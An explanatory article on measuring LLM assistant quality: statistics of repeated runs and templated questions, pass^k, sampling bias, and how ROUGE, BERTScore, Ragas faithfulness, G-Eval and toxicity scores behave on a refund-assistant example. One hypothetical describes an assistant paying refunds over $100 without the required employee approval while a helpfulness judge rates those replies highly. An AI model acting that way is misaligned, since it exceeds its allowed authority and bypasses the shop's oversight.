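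A common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same task as separate questions. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. Adding more runs kept shrinking the incorrect figure but barely reduced the correct one, because there were still only 20 tasks.

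More runs are enough in one case, when the shop cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as 20 that the assistant must always get right. It then isn't trying to generalise to other questions, so it can make its estimate as precise as it likes by rerunning the list.

### Questions that resemble each other

Different questions may still be too alike to count separately. Suppose the developer writes ten refund questions and then turns each into ten versions by swapping the jacket for shoes, a lamp and so on. That makes 100 questions, but an assistant that misreads one version will probably misread the other nine too.

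Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on a benchmark that generates school problems from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

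A formula from survey research predicts most of this. If each group contains *m* questions and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the variance is therefore 7.7 times as large, and the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The measured effect was larger, mainly because the 100-template sample used up much of a small pool of templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Qiu's estimate was much lower, 0.037, for software problems grouped by the project they come from, and 40 problems from two projects were equivalent to about 26 random ones.

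Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary standard error. But this correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still understates the uncertainty in small tests, so a developer with ten templates would do better to write new questions than to refine the statistics. Questions from real conversations can also form groups, such as when thirty customers write in about the same faulty zip.

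### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two assistants with the same average can behave very differently on repeated requests. Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures the probability that all *k* succeed. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, where consistency matters more than an occasional success. Anthropic's guide to agent evals gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%.

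With *c* successes in *n* recorded runs of a question, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. They give the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. Seven good replies out of ten give a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 29%. Simply cubing 0.7 would give 34%, which Milletarì and Kundu show is too high on average.

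The developer has to calculate these numbers for each question and then average them. Calculating them from the overall success rate gives the wrong answer when questions differ in difficulty. The refund assistant succeeds 93.2% of the time, and 0.932¹⁰ is 49%, but its true pass^10 is 73% because most of its questions are easy.

The same effect is much larger in a benchmark of business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 of these tasks, 20 times each, and checked whether the right records had changed at the end. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times (its pass^20). If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%, so it must have almost always solved many of the tasks and seldom solved others. Kimi-K3 was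 only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% every time.

Informal testing tends to end up measuring something like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k replies is good. A developer who gets a poor reply, presses "regenerate" and likes the second one has learned that the assistant can answer the question, but not how often it does so in the first reply, which is the only one the customer sees.

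### Where the sample comes from

The formulas for estimating a failure rate on customers' questions, or for comparing two versions on them, require a random sample of what customers ask. Vibe checks rarely use one. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, the most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work and comparing outputs side by side. This suits someone choosing a model for personal use, because their own tasks are the ones that matter, but the refund developer is testing for customers, whose questions may differ from the developer's own.

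Suppose that 95% of the questions the developer thinks of are simple ones, when the true share is 80%. The expected failure rate in the test is then about 2.5% instead of 6.8%. If the developer runs 1,000 such questions and 25 fail, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 3.7%, which is narrow but far below the true rate. A larger hand-picked sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that reruns can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

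A random sample can also be biased if it draws the wrong unit. When Qiu picked software projects at random and then took problems from each, small projects counted as much as large ones, and scores were three to four points lower than on the full benchmark. The shop would have the same problem if it drew an equal number of conversations from each product category.

A developer who relies on memory can misjudge how often a model fails, because some outputs are easier to remember than others. Suppose that 20% of replies fail, and the developer remembers every success but forgets half of the failures because the question seemed badly worded or the second attempt worked. The remembered failure rate is then 11%. Memory can also make the rate seem too high, since one severe failure may be remembered longer than fifty ordinary successes. Without a record, nobody can tell which error has occurred.

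Stopping when the results look good is another way of selecting them. Suppose again that 20% of replies fail. The developer edits the prompt, tries five new questions, and repeats this until all five replies look right. Even if none of the edits has any effect, there is a 70% chance of finishing within three rounds. The last round looks like evidence that the final edit worked, but the developer would have carried on if it had gone badly. Some statistical tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results, but they require stronger evidence, and it is simpler to fix the number of questions in advance.

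The reader's standard can also change. On Monday the developer accepts "about a month" as a statement of the return limit, but by Friday, after reading many replies and thinking about what customers need, rejects it. This is called criteria drift, and the new standard may well be better. But if 6% of replies use that phrase, the pass rate falls by six points even though the assistant hasn't changed. A developer who has kept the old replies can regrade them by Friday's rule, preferably shuffled with the new ones to hide which version of the assistant wrote each.

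### When a handful is enough

Larger improvements take far fewer than 900 questions to detect. By the formula above, an improvement from 50% to 80% takes about 36 questions per version, and one from 50% to 90% takes about 17, though the formula is only approximate for samples this small. Improvements this large are common early in a project, such as when the developer adds the return policy to the prompt and most replies become correct.

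In its guide, Anthropic says that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing and intuition at this stage. For a first formal test it recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes often have large, noticeable effects. The arithmetic supports this advice, and a small test is also quick to write. A developer can write 30 refund questions in an afternoon, while a team that waits until it has 900 will probably make its early decisions without a test.

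Some problems can be found with even fewer outputs. If the software retrieves last year's policy page for every question, the error will show in the first reply about the return limit. One trace in which the assistant pays out $140 without asking an employee is enough to justify a fix, however rarely this happens, because the shop's rule allows no exceptions.

A test built from past failures samples only what has gone wrong, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often customers get good replies. An assistant that passes 30 out of 50 cases may be serving 95% of customers well, and one that passes all 50 may be failing in ways that nobody has reported. The test can check whether known problems are fixed and stay fixed. To estimate the overall rate of good replies, the shop needs a separate random sample of conversations.

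The test also needs more questions as the assistant improves. Once the obvious faults are gone, the remaining ones are rarer and each fix has a smaller effect. Going from 90% to 95% good replies halves the number of bad ones, but confirming it takes about 430 questions per version without pairing.

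## How do ready-made metrics compute their scores?

A ready-made metric turns a few texts into a number. One of the texts is always the reply. The others vary from metric to metric, and they largely determine which mistakes the metric can register. In their most common forms, the metrics receive the following:

| Metric | Reference answer | Customer's question | Retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
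| BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, embedding similarity | Yes | No | No |
| Faithfulness | No | Only to help split the reply into claims | Yes |
| Answer relevance | No | Yes | No |
| LLM judge of coherence or helpfulness | Usually not | Usually | Only if the developer adds them |
| Toxicity classifier | No | No | No |

The table has no column for the shop's order database because none of these metrics normally uses it. A reply that says "I've refunded your $60" can therefore score well on all of them even if the assistant never issues the refund.

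### Shared words

BLEU dates from 2002 and is a metric for machine translation. ROUGE dates from 2004 and is for summaries. Both compare an output with a reference answer by counting the words they have in common. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, looks at single words:

precision = shared words / words in the reply

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

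A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in both texts.

Suppose a customer asks whether she can get her money back, and the reference answer is "You can get a refund within 30 days of purchase." If the assistant replies "You can get a refund within 90 days of purchase", it gives the wrong deadline. But nine of its ten words are in the reference, which also has ten words, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. The reply "Yes, if you ask no later than 30 days after buying it" is correct, but it has 12 words and shares only "you", "30" and "days" with the reference, so its precision is 3/12, its recall is 3/10 and its F1 is about 0.27.

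ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L with the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. BLEU calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product). Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the score of an output with *c* words by exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if the reference has more words, *r*. These are the scores for four possible replies, ignoring punctuation and capital letters:

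| Reply | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You can get a refund within 90 days of purchase" (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| "You can get a refund within 30 or 90 days of purchase" (contradictory) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| "Within 30 days of purchase" (right) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| "Yes, if you ask no later than 30 days after buying it" (right) | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 |

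Both bad replies score higher than both good ones on every metric. All of the short reply's words match, but BLEU gives it only 0.37 because it is half as long as the reference, which incurs a penalty of exp(1 − 10/5) = 0.37. The last reply gets 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and one zero makes the product zero. BLEU normally adds up its counts over an entire test set, so one such sentence has little effect. Versions for single sentences smooth the zeros.

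Counting shared words makes more sense for translation and summarization, the tasks these metrics were originally designed for. Two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, and a summary that shares many words with a human-written one probably covers the same events. In a support reply, a single number may be the whole answer, but these metrics give it no more weight than the word "a".

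"A ROUGE score of 0.9" can also refer to several different calculations. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines ROUGE as recall alone, and by that definition the contradictory reply would score a perfect 1. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* returns precision, recall and F1 separately. Google Research's *ROUGE score* package can reduce words to their stems before comparing them. The js-rouge package in Chromium's code repository is case-sensitive by default, so "Hello World" and "hello world" have a ROUGE-1 score of 0. With that setting, "you" in the longer correct reply no longer matches "You" in the reference, and the reply's score falls from 0.27 to 0.18.

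Two related metrics check for the whole reference answer instead of counting shared words. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) describe them in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*. Exact match passes an output only if it is identical to the reference, while lexical match passes any output that contains the reference. If the shop shortens its reference to "30 days", exact match fails both correct replies because they contain other words. Lexical match passes both and fails the reply with 90 days. But it also fails a correct reply that says "thirty days" and passes the incorrect reply "You can't return anything for the first 30 days".

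All of these metrics depend on the reference being right for this customer at this moment. They don't receive the shop's policy, so if the shop extends the limit to 45 days and nobody updates the test file, an outdated reply will score high and a correct one will lose points. They also don't receive the customer's situation, so a reply that matches a general reference perfectly may still mislead her if she bought the jacket 31 days ago.

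### Similar representations

BERTScore is designed to give credit for paraphrases. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more exact wording with the reference.

To compare meanings, the software runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with similar uses tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions. The embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "return" in "return the jacket" and "return" in "return flight" get different ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

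cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. For a reference *x* and a reply *y*, with |*x*| and |*y*| tokens,

recall = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

precision = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

and the formula for F1 is the same as before. "Buying" can now earn most of a point for its similarity to "purchase", so the longer correct reply should do much better than it did on ROUGE.

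The wrong reply also scores well. "30" and "90" are both numbers that come before "days", so their embeddings are probably similar. Suppose, for illustration, that the nine shared words each have a similarity of 0.99 and the two numbers have a similarity of 0.90. Then precision, recall and F1 are all (9 × 0.99 + 0.90)/10, or about 0.98. The mismatch between the numbers does lower the score, but their similarity counts for only a tenth of it.

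An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference answers that contain it, apart from some smoothing for unknown words. This would normally help, but it could be a problem for the shop. If every reference in its test file mentions 30 days, the share is 1 and the weight of "30" is 0, so the limit has no effect on recall. Precision uses the weights of the words in the reply, so "90" would still get a high weight if no reference contains it.

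Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They calculate the average score *b* of a million random pairs of unrelated sentences, then replace each score *s* with (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, the wrong reply's score would change from 0.98 to 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change which of two replies scores higher, but a team that compares its score with someone else's has to know whether both were rescaled.

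Embedding similarity, a simpler metric, computes one embedding for each text and takes the cosine between the two embeddings. It is quick, but it doesn't show which words lowered the score. Search systems use it to find passages close to a question, and hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends it for debugging such searches. The article also suggests averaging the similarity over all pairs in a set of outputs to see how varied they are.

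BERTScore and embedding similarity receive no more information than ROUGE. If the reference gives last year's limit, a reply that gives this year's limit will lose points for disagreeing with it, however good the embeddings are.

### Claims and retrieved text

Writing reference answers takes time, and live conversations don't come with any. The metrics that Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed for *Ragas* don't need them. Ragas is an open-source toolkit for testing applications that look up documents before they answer, as the refund assistant does. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

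The best known of these metrics is faithfulness. An LLM judge first gets the question and the reply, with an instruction to turn each sentence of the reply into one or more short statements. It then gets the statements and the retrieved text, and decides for each statement whether the text supports it, with a brief explanation before each yes or no. If *S* is the set of statements and *V* is the set of supported ones,

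faithfulness = |*V*| / |*S*|

Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation uses the same formula today. In its example, the retrieved text describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The reply is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The judge splits the reply into two statements, then finds the one about the country supported and the one about the date unsupported, so the score is 0.5. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) follows the same two steps and uses the prompt for splitting answers that Es and colleagues published.

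If the software has retrieved the current policy, faithfulness can give a low score to the 90-day reply that ROUGE and BERTScore scored highly. The score depends on how the judge splits the sentence. If the judge treats it as one statement, the score is 0 because the policy doesn't support it. If the judge splits it into "the customer can get a refund" and "the limit is 90 days", the score is 0.5. The formula also gives every statement equal weight, so a reply with nine harmless supported statements and the wrong limit would get 0.9.

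Suppose the search returns last year's page, with its limit of 14 days. A reply that gives the limit as 14 days is wrong but scores 1 for faithfulness, because the retrieved text fully supports it. A reply that gives the correct limit of 30 days scores 0. Faithfulness measures agreement with the retrieved text, and the metric receives no information that could show the page is out of date. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* makes the related point that an unfaithful answer can happen to be correct.

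Some toolkits classify claims differently. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric* documentation, for a toolkit in the programming language Elixir, distinguishes claims that the text contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. Ragas counts both as unsupported. The distinction matters to the shop because a wrong limit is much worse than an unverifiable remark about the jacket's popularity.

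A smaller model can do the checking more cheaply. Ragas can hand the second step to a free classifier trained to detect hallucinations. In *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* (2024), Yan describes a version for summaries that uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. He drops the score for "neither", applies softmax to the other two and takes the probability of contradiction. Dropping "neither" can make a summary look like a probable contradiction even when the model scores it as mostly unrelated to the source. For example, if the scores are 1 for entailment, 2 for contradiction and 4 for neither, the probability of contradiction is 11% with all three scores included and 73% without "neither".

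Developers rarely have to write any of this themselves. In Databricks, for example, they can create a scorer by passing the name "Faithfulness" and a judge model to one function. The Databricks example uses GPT-5 mini as the judge, the Ragas documentation uses GPT-4o mini, and Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Two teams that report a faithfulness of 0.9 may therefore have used different judges, which can split and check the same reply differently.

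They may even define faithfulness differently. In *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025), Malin and colleagues define it as how well an answer agrees with a reference answer, as rated by a model. By this definition, the 14-day reply would be unfaithful if the reference is up to date.

### Questions rebuilt from the answer

Ragas calculates answer relevance in a roundabout way. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy* documentation, a model reads the reply and writes questions it could be answering, three by default. The software converts these and the customer's question into embeddings, and the score is the average cosine similarity:

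answer relevance = (1/*n*) Σᵢ cos(*q*ᵢ, *q*)

Here *q* is the embedding of the customer's question and *q*ᵢ the embedding of the *i*th generated question. The idea is that a good answer contains enough information to reconstruct the question. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, but the answer is only that France is in western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location, so their similarity to the original question will be lower.

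The score has no natural pass mark. In the documentation's example, a direct, correct answer to a question about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. Even when an answer is fully relevant, a generated question can be worded slightly differently from the original.

Ragas states that this metric doesn't evaluate factual accuracy. The replies with 30 and 90 days would both lead to a question like "How long do I have to get a refund?", so they should get nearly the same score. The metric doesn't take the policy or the retrieved text as input, so its score can't reflect which limit is correct.

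A response relevancy metric can give a low score to a good reply. A shop might want its assistant to answer a request for a $140 refund with something like "I can't approve this myself, so I've passed it to a colleague." AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas logic, sets the score to 0 if the judge marks every generation as noncommittal, and a judge might well do that for this reply. Langfuse's metric of the same name instead uses a judge that answers yes or no. Its prompt tells the judge to count a refusal as not relevant "even if refusing was appropriate", but the metric records refusals in a separate field, so a developer can find and review them.

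Other scores in these toolkits measure the search itself. Es and colleagues defined context relevance as the share of retrieved sentences that the judge rates as useful for answering the question. Retrieving a lot of padding, which costs money and can distract the model, lowers the score. But last year's return policy can score as high as this year's, because it is just as focused. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, pairs faithfulness and answer relevance with context precision and context recall, to help separate search failures from writing failures. Context recall measures how much of a reference answer the retrieved text supports. If the reference answer gives a return period of 30 days and the retrieved page gives 14, context recall would be low, which indicates a search failure. However, somebody has to write the reference answer and keep it current.

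### Grades from a language model

An LLM judge can also grade a reply directly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used method. To grade the coherence of a news summary, the developer writes a prompt that describes the task and explains that a coherent summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence, rather than being a heap of related information. The prompt also sets a scale from 1 to 5. The model then writes its own evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a logical order. Finally, it receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a single number.

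People need to check the generated steps. In one version that Liu and colleagues print, the judge has to assign a score "on a scale of 1 to 10", but 5 is defined as the highest score.

Judges mostly give whole numbers, and on some tasks they give nearly everything a 3, which makes it hard to tell outputs apart. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score *s*ᵢ by the probability *p*(*s*ᵢ) that the judge would give it:

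score = Σᵢ *p*(*s*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ

If the judge would give a 3 with probability 10%, a 4 with 60% and a 5 with 30%, the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5, or 4.2. GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of runs that gave each number as its probability. Developers who use a current reasoning model as a judge may have to do the same.

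The 4.2 is an average grade with no unit, not the share of customers who got a good reply. An increase from 4.2 to 4.4 could mean that a few terrible replies disappeared or that many decent ones became slightly smoother.

To grade helpfulness instead, a developer can replace the definition of coherence and keep the rest of the recipe. The judge then typically receives the customer's question and the reply. Thirty and 90 days are both ordinary return periods, so a judge without the policy has no good reason to prefer one, and it might even find 90 days more helpful. It also can't tell from the reply "I've passed your refund to a colleague" whether the colleague ever received it.

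These limits come from the inputs, which a developer can change. A judge given the current policy and a record of the tool calls could check both replies. But the developer would then be deciding what counts as a failure for this shop, and the metric would no longer be ready-made.

### Toxicity

Toxicity classifiers need the least information. For years, many researchers used Perspective API, a free service from the Google unit Jigsaw that helps websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and several other attributes. According to Conversation AI, the research project behind the API, the toxicity model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people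 have called toxic.

Perspective API takes a text and returns a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gets 0.9. Because the score estimates likelihood, a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that many readers miss.

Testers usually score a whole model by counting the outputs above a threshold. According to Yan, HELM, a large benchmark of language models, counted every output that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. A threshold hides how close the outputs are to it. If all of a model's outputs scored 0.49, its toxicity rate would be 0%, but if they all scored 0.51, it would be 100%. The rate also depends heavily on the prompts. Most models in HELM produced very little toxic text in ordinary tasks such as summarisation, but several produced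 it at least 10% of the time when the prompts were designed to provoke it.

Such a classifier can detect an insult from the refund assistant but not a wrong limit, because it receives neither the policy nor the question. A polite reply that wrongly refuses a refund will score close to 0, which is the best possible result.

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another service. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has a "toxic" category with a definition very similar to Perspective's. The two services may still score the same text differently, so a team that has tracked toxicity with Perspective would need to score some of the same outputs with both before the shutdown. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a later change in scores came from its application or from the new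 classifier.

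## When does a generic metric mislead?

A metric can be computed correctly and still measure the wrong thing. The construct validity of a "helpfulness" score is how well it measures helpfulness. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as helpfulness, intelligence or quality. In an example from Bean and colleagues, a model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, while a high score on one with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

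Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a score is valid. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the metric's definition covers the property, whether its scores correlate with a trusted standard such as human ratings, and how the scores respond to edits. A good score should fall when an edit makes the output worse and stay about the same when an edit only rewords it. Most published evidence on generic metrics consists of correlations with human ratings.

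A generic metric can mislead a team in four ways. It may measure a different property from the one the team cares about, or measure the right property badly in the team's domain. It may hide a rare but serious failure in an average. Or it may stop tracking quality once people optimise for it.

### Higher helpfulness, more forbidden refunds

Suppose the shop's developer rewrites the prompt to make the refund assistant more accommodating. An LLM judge without access to the shop's rules grades the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average grade across most conversations rises from 4.0 to 4.3. But the assistant now pays out more than $100 without asking an employee in 8% of conversations, up from 2%. The judge gives those replies a 5 because the customers got their money immediately.

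The overall average rises from 4.02 to 4.36, which makes the new prompt look clearly better. But if the shop has 1,000 refund conversations a month, the new prompt also causes 80 forbidden refunds instead of 20. The judge's scores do roughly reflect how pleased a customer would be, but the shop needs to know whether the assistant followed its rules. In these conversations, a pleased customer is a sign that the assistant broke them.

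Even if the developer gave the judge the rule, so that every forbidden refund got a 1, the average would still rise, from 3.94 to 4.04. The judge would now grade each reply correctly, and the problem would come from the averaging. A forbidden refund lowers a reply's grade by 3.3 points, and eleven other replies can make up for that by improving by 0.3 points each. The shop never agreed to this trade, so it should count forbidden refunds separately and decide how many it can accept, which in this case is none.

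An average over thousands of conversations hardly moves when one reply is wrong, even though that one mistake can be expensive. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's bereavement fares. In 2024 a tribunal found the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation.

### The right property in the wrong domain

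Beauchemin and colleagues studied whether existing metrics could measure if a simplified insurance contract keeps its legal meaning. Preserving legal meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving ordinary meaning. In everyday speech "automobile" and "vehicle" are often interchangeable, but under Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile. GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 French passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal meaning.

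The scores of seven existing metrics correlated with the students' average ratings at between −0.05 and 0.46. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) BERTScore had the highest correlation, but on the same ten-point scale it was higher than the human rating for 82% of the test passages. Overrating is more dangerous than underrating because it lets bad simplifications through. JUDGEBERT, a model the researchers trained on some of the ratings, reached a correlation of 0.74 on passages it hadn't trained on.

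The comparison is a little unfair, since six of the seven metrics relied on English-language models. The students also agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, a developer who picked BERTScore from a toolkit to check French contracts could easily make the same mistake, and the score would not reveal it.

Hallucination metrics can also work well on one dataset and poorly on another. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared several with human labels on five sets of dialogues and answers. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue data, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three sets from one benchmark, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from another. A GPT-4 judge's scores varied less, from 0.66 to 0.84, though Critic beat it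 on two of the five sets.

Two other metrics labelled every output in two of the sets as a hallucination. Because most of those outputs were hallucinations, the labels were often right and largely matched those of better metrics. The reverse can happen at the shop. If 95% of replies are correct, a checker that passes every reply is 95% accurate but never finds a failure.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether ROUGE can identify hallucinations. Many researchers count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3. Three people checked 200 answers that a small Mistral model had given to real Google searches. The ROUGE rule flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The published rates imply that it flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. An LLM judge flagged as many wrong answers but only 24 correct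 ones.

ROUGE isn't usually that bad. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They also compared five metrics on three full datasets, with the judge's labels as the standard. They measured each metric by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen good output a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. ROUGE had the highest AUROC of the five, with 0.88 for one model's answers and 0.83 for the other's. BERTScore, a newer and more sophisticated metric, got 0.77 and 0.73.

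Short answers seem to be easier to score. Malin and colleagues, who define faithfulness as agreement with a reference answer, found that most metrics correlated more strongly with human judgements on short answers than on long ones. The highest correlation, 0.815, came from a language model that graded short answers on a scale.

But ROUGE sometimes does well on long answers too. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to German law exam problems without knowing who or what had written it. People had written a third of the solutions alone and a third with AI help, and language models had written the rest. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with the reviewers' average grade, and BLEU had 0.70. An LLM judge with a detailed grading scheme reached 0.76 on the solutions by people and 0.64 on those by models. ROUGE therefore did about as well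 on the models' solutions as a judge built for the task, though 15 solutions are far too few to show which is better.

Word overlap probably works here because good solutions to German law exams follow the same steps and cite the same statutes, so they share many words with the reference. The reviewers also had a reference solution to grade against, which makes some correlation between overlap and their grades likely.

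This success didn't carry over well to other German law questions. Nagl and colleagues used their LLM judge to score thousands more outputs that had no human grades. The correlation between ROUGE and the judge was 0.69 on 180 solutions to the same exam problems, 0.52 on about 7,000 solutions to published exam cases, and 0.25 on about 6,400 short answers. A team that validated ROUGE on the first set and then used it on short answers would be relying on a much weaker signal than it thought.

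### Does it help to search for a better metric?

A team could try many generic metrics and keep the best. Ryan and colleagues did this with 48 metrics. For each of five tasks, they picked the metric that agreed best with human feedback on one set of outputs, then tested it on another set. They compared it with a plain LLM judge and with their own method, AutoMetrics, which uses a language model to write criteria for the task, adds existing metrics that look relevant, and weights them all using a regression on human feedback.

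They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is the share of output pairs that the metric orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A tau of 0.3 therefore means that the metric orders 65% of pairs correctly.

| Task | Best existing metric | Plain LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplifying sentences | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
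| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code completion | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The existing metrics did well on chatbot helpfulness, where the collection included specialised metrics, but were far behind on product descriptions and travel plans, where it had none. Most applications are more like the last two. Code completion was hard for every method.

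These results don't show that a metric written for the task is always better. In a separate comparison on development data, existing metrics alone beat newly written ones alone on chatbot helpfulness (0.38 against 0.31) and code completion (0.16 against 0.13). The AutoMetrics figures in the table also depend on the judge model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, AutoMetrics scored −0.03 on travel plans, although that dataset had only 72 plans. Even the highest figure in the table, 0.38, means the metric ranks roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

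### Why a good correlation can still pick the wrong version

A metric's correlation with ratings depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Beauchemin and colleagues added sentence pairs to their data that were easy to compare for meaning, some identical and some unrelated. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings jumped from 0.46 to 0.94, though it was no better at scoring the real simplifications and its typical error over the whole set grew. The correlation rose because the easy cases spread the ratings out, and almost any metric can tell a perfect copy from an unrelated sentence.

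When a developer compares two prompts, both probably produce good answers to most questions, and the differences between them are small. A correlation from a study that mixed excellent and terrible outputs is weak evidence that the metric can detect those differences.

The two versions may also differ in something that affects the score but not the quality. Suppose a metric's score is *b* times an output's quality plus an error *e*, which includes the effects of length, style and so on. The difference between the two versions' average scores is then

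difference in score = *b* × (difference in quality) + (difference in average *e*)

A generic metric's random errors average out over enough outputs, but a consistent bias towards one version does not. Suppose the metric penalises short replies, and a new prompt always produces shorter replies than the old one. The new prompt might improve quality enough to add 0.01 to the average score, while its shorter replies lower it by 0.03. The old prompt will then score 0.02 higher, and testing more questions will only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

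Something like this seems to have happened in BenGER. On the published exam cases, the LLM judge gave Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 58.7 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 51.5. BLEU reversed the order, scoring Sonnet almost twice as high as Opus (0.081 against 0.042). Each model solved 581 cases, so chance can't explain the reversal. It is probably due to length, because Sonnet wrote about 2,800 words per solution and Opus about 1,700, and BLEU penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. Among the other models, too, the ones that wrote the longest solutions mostly had the highest BLEU scores.

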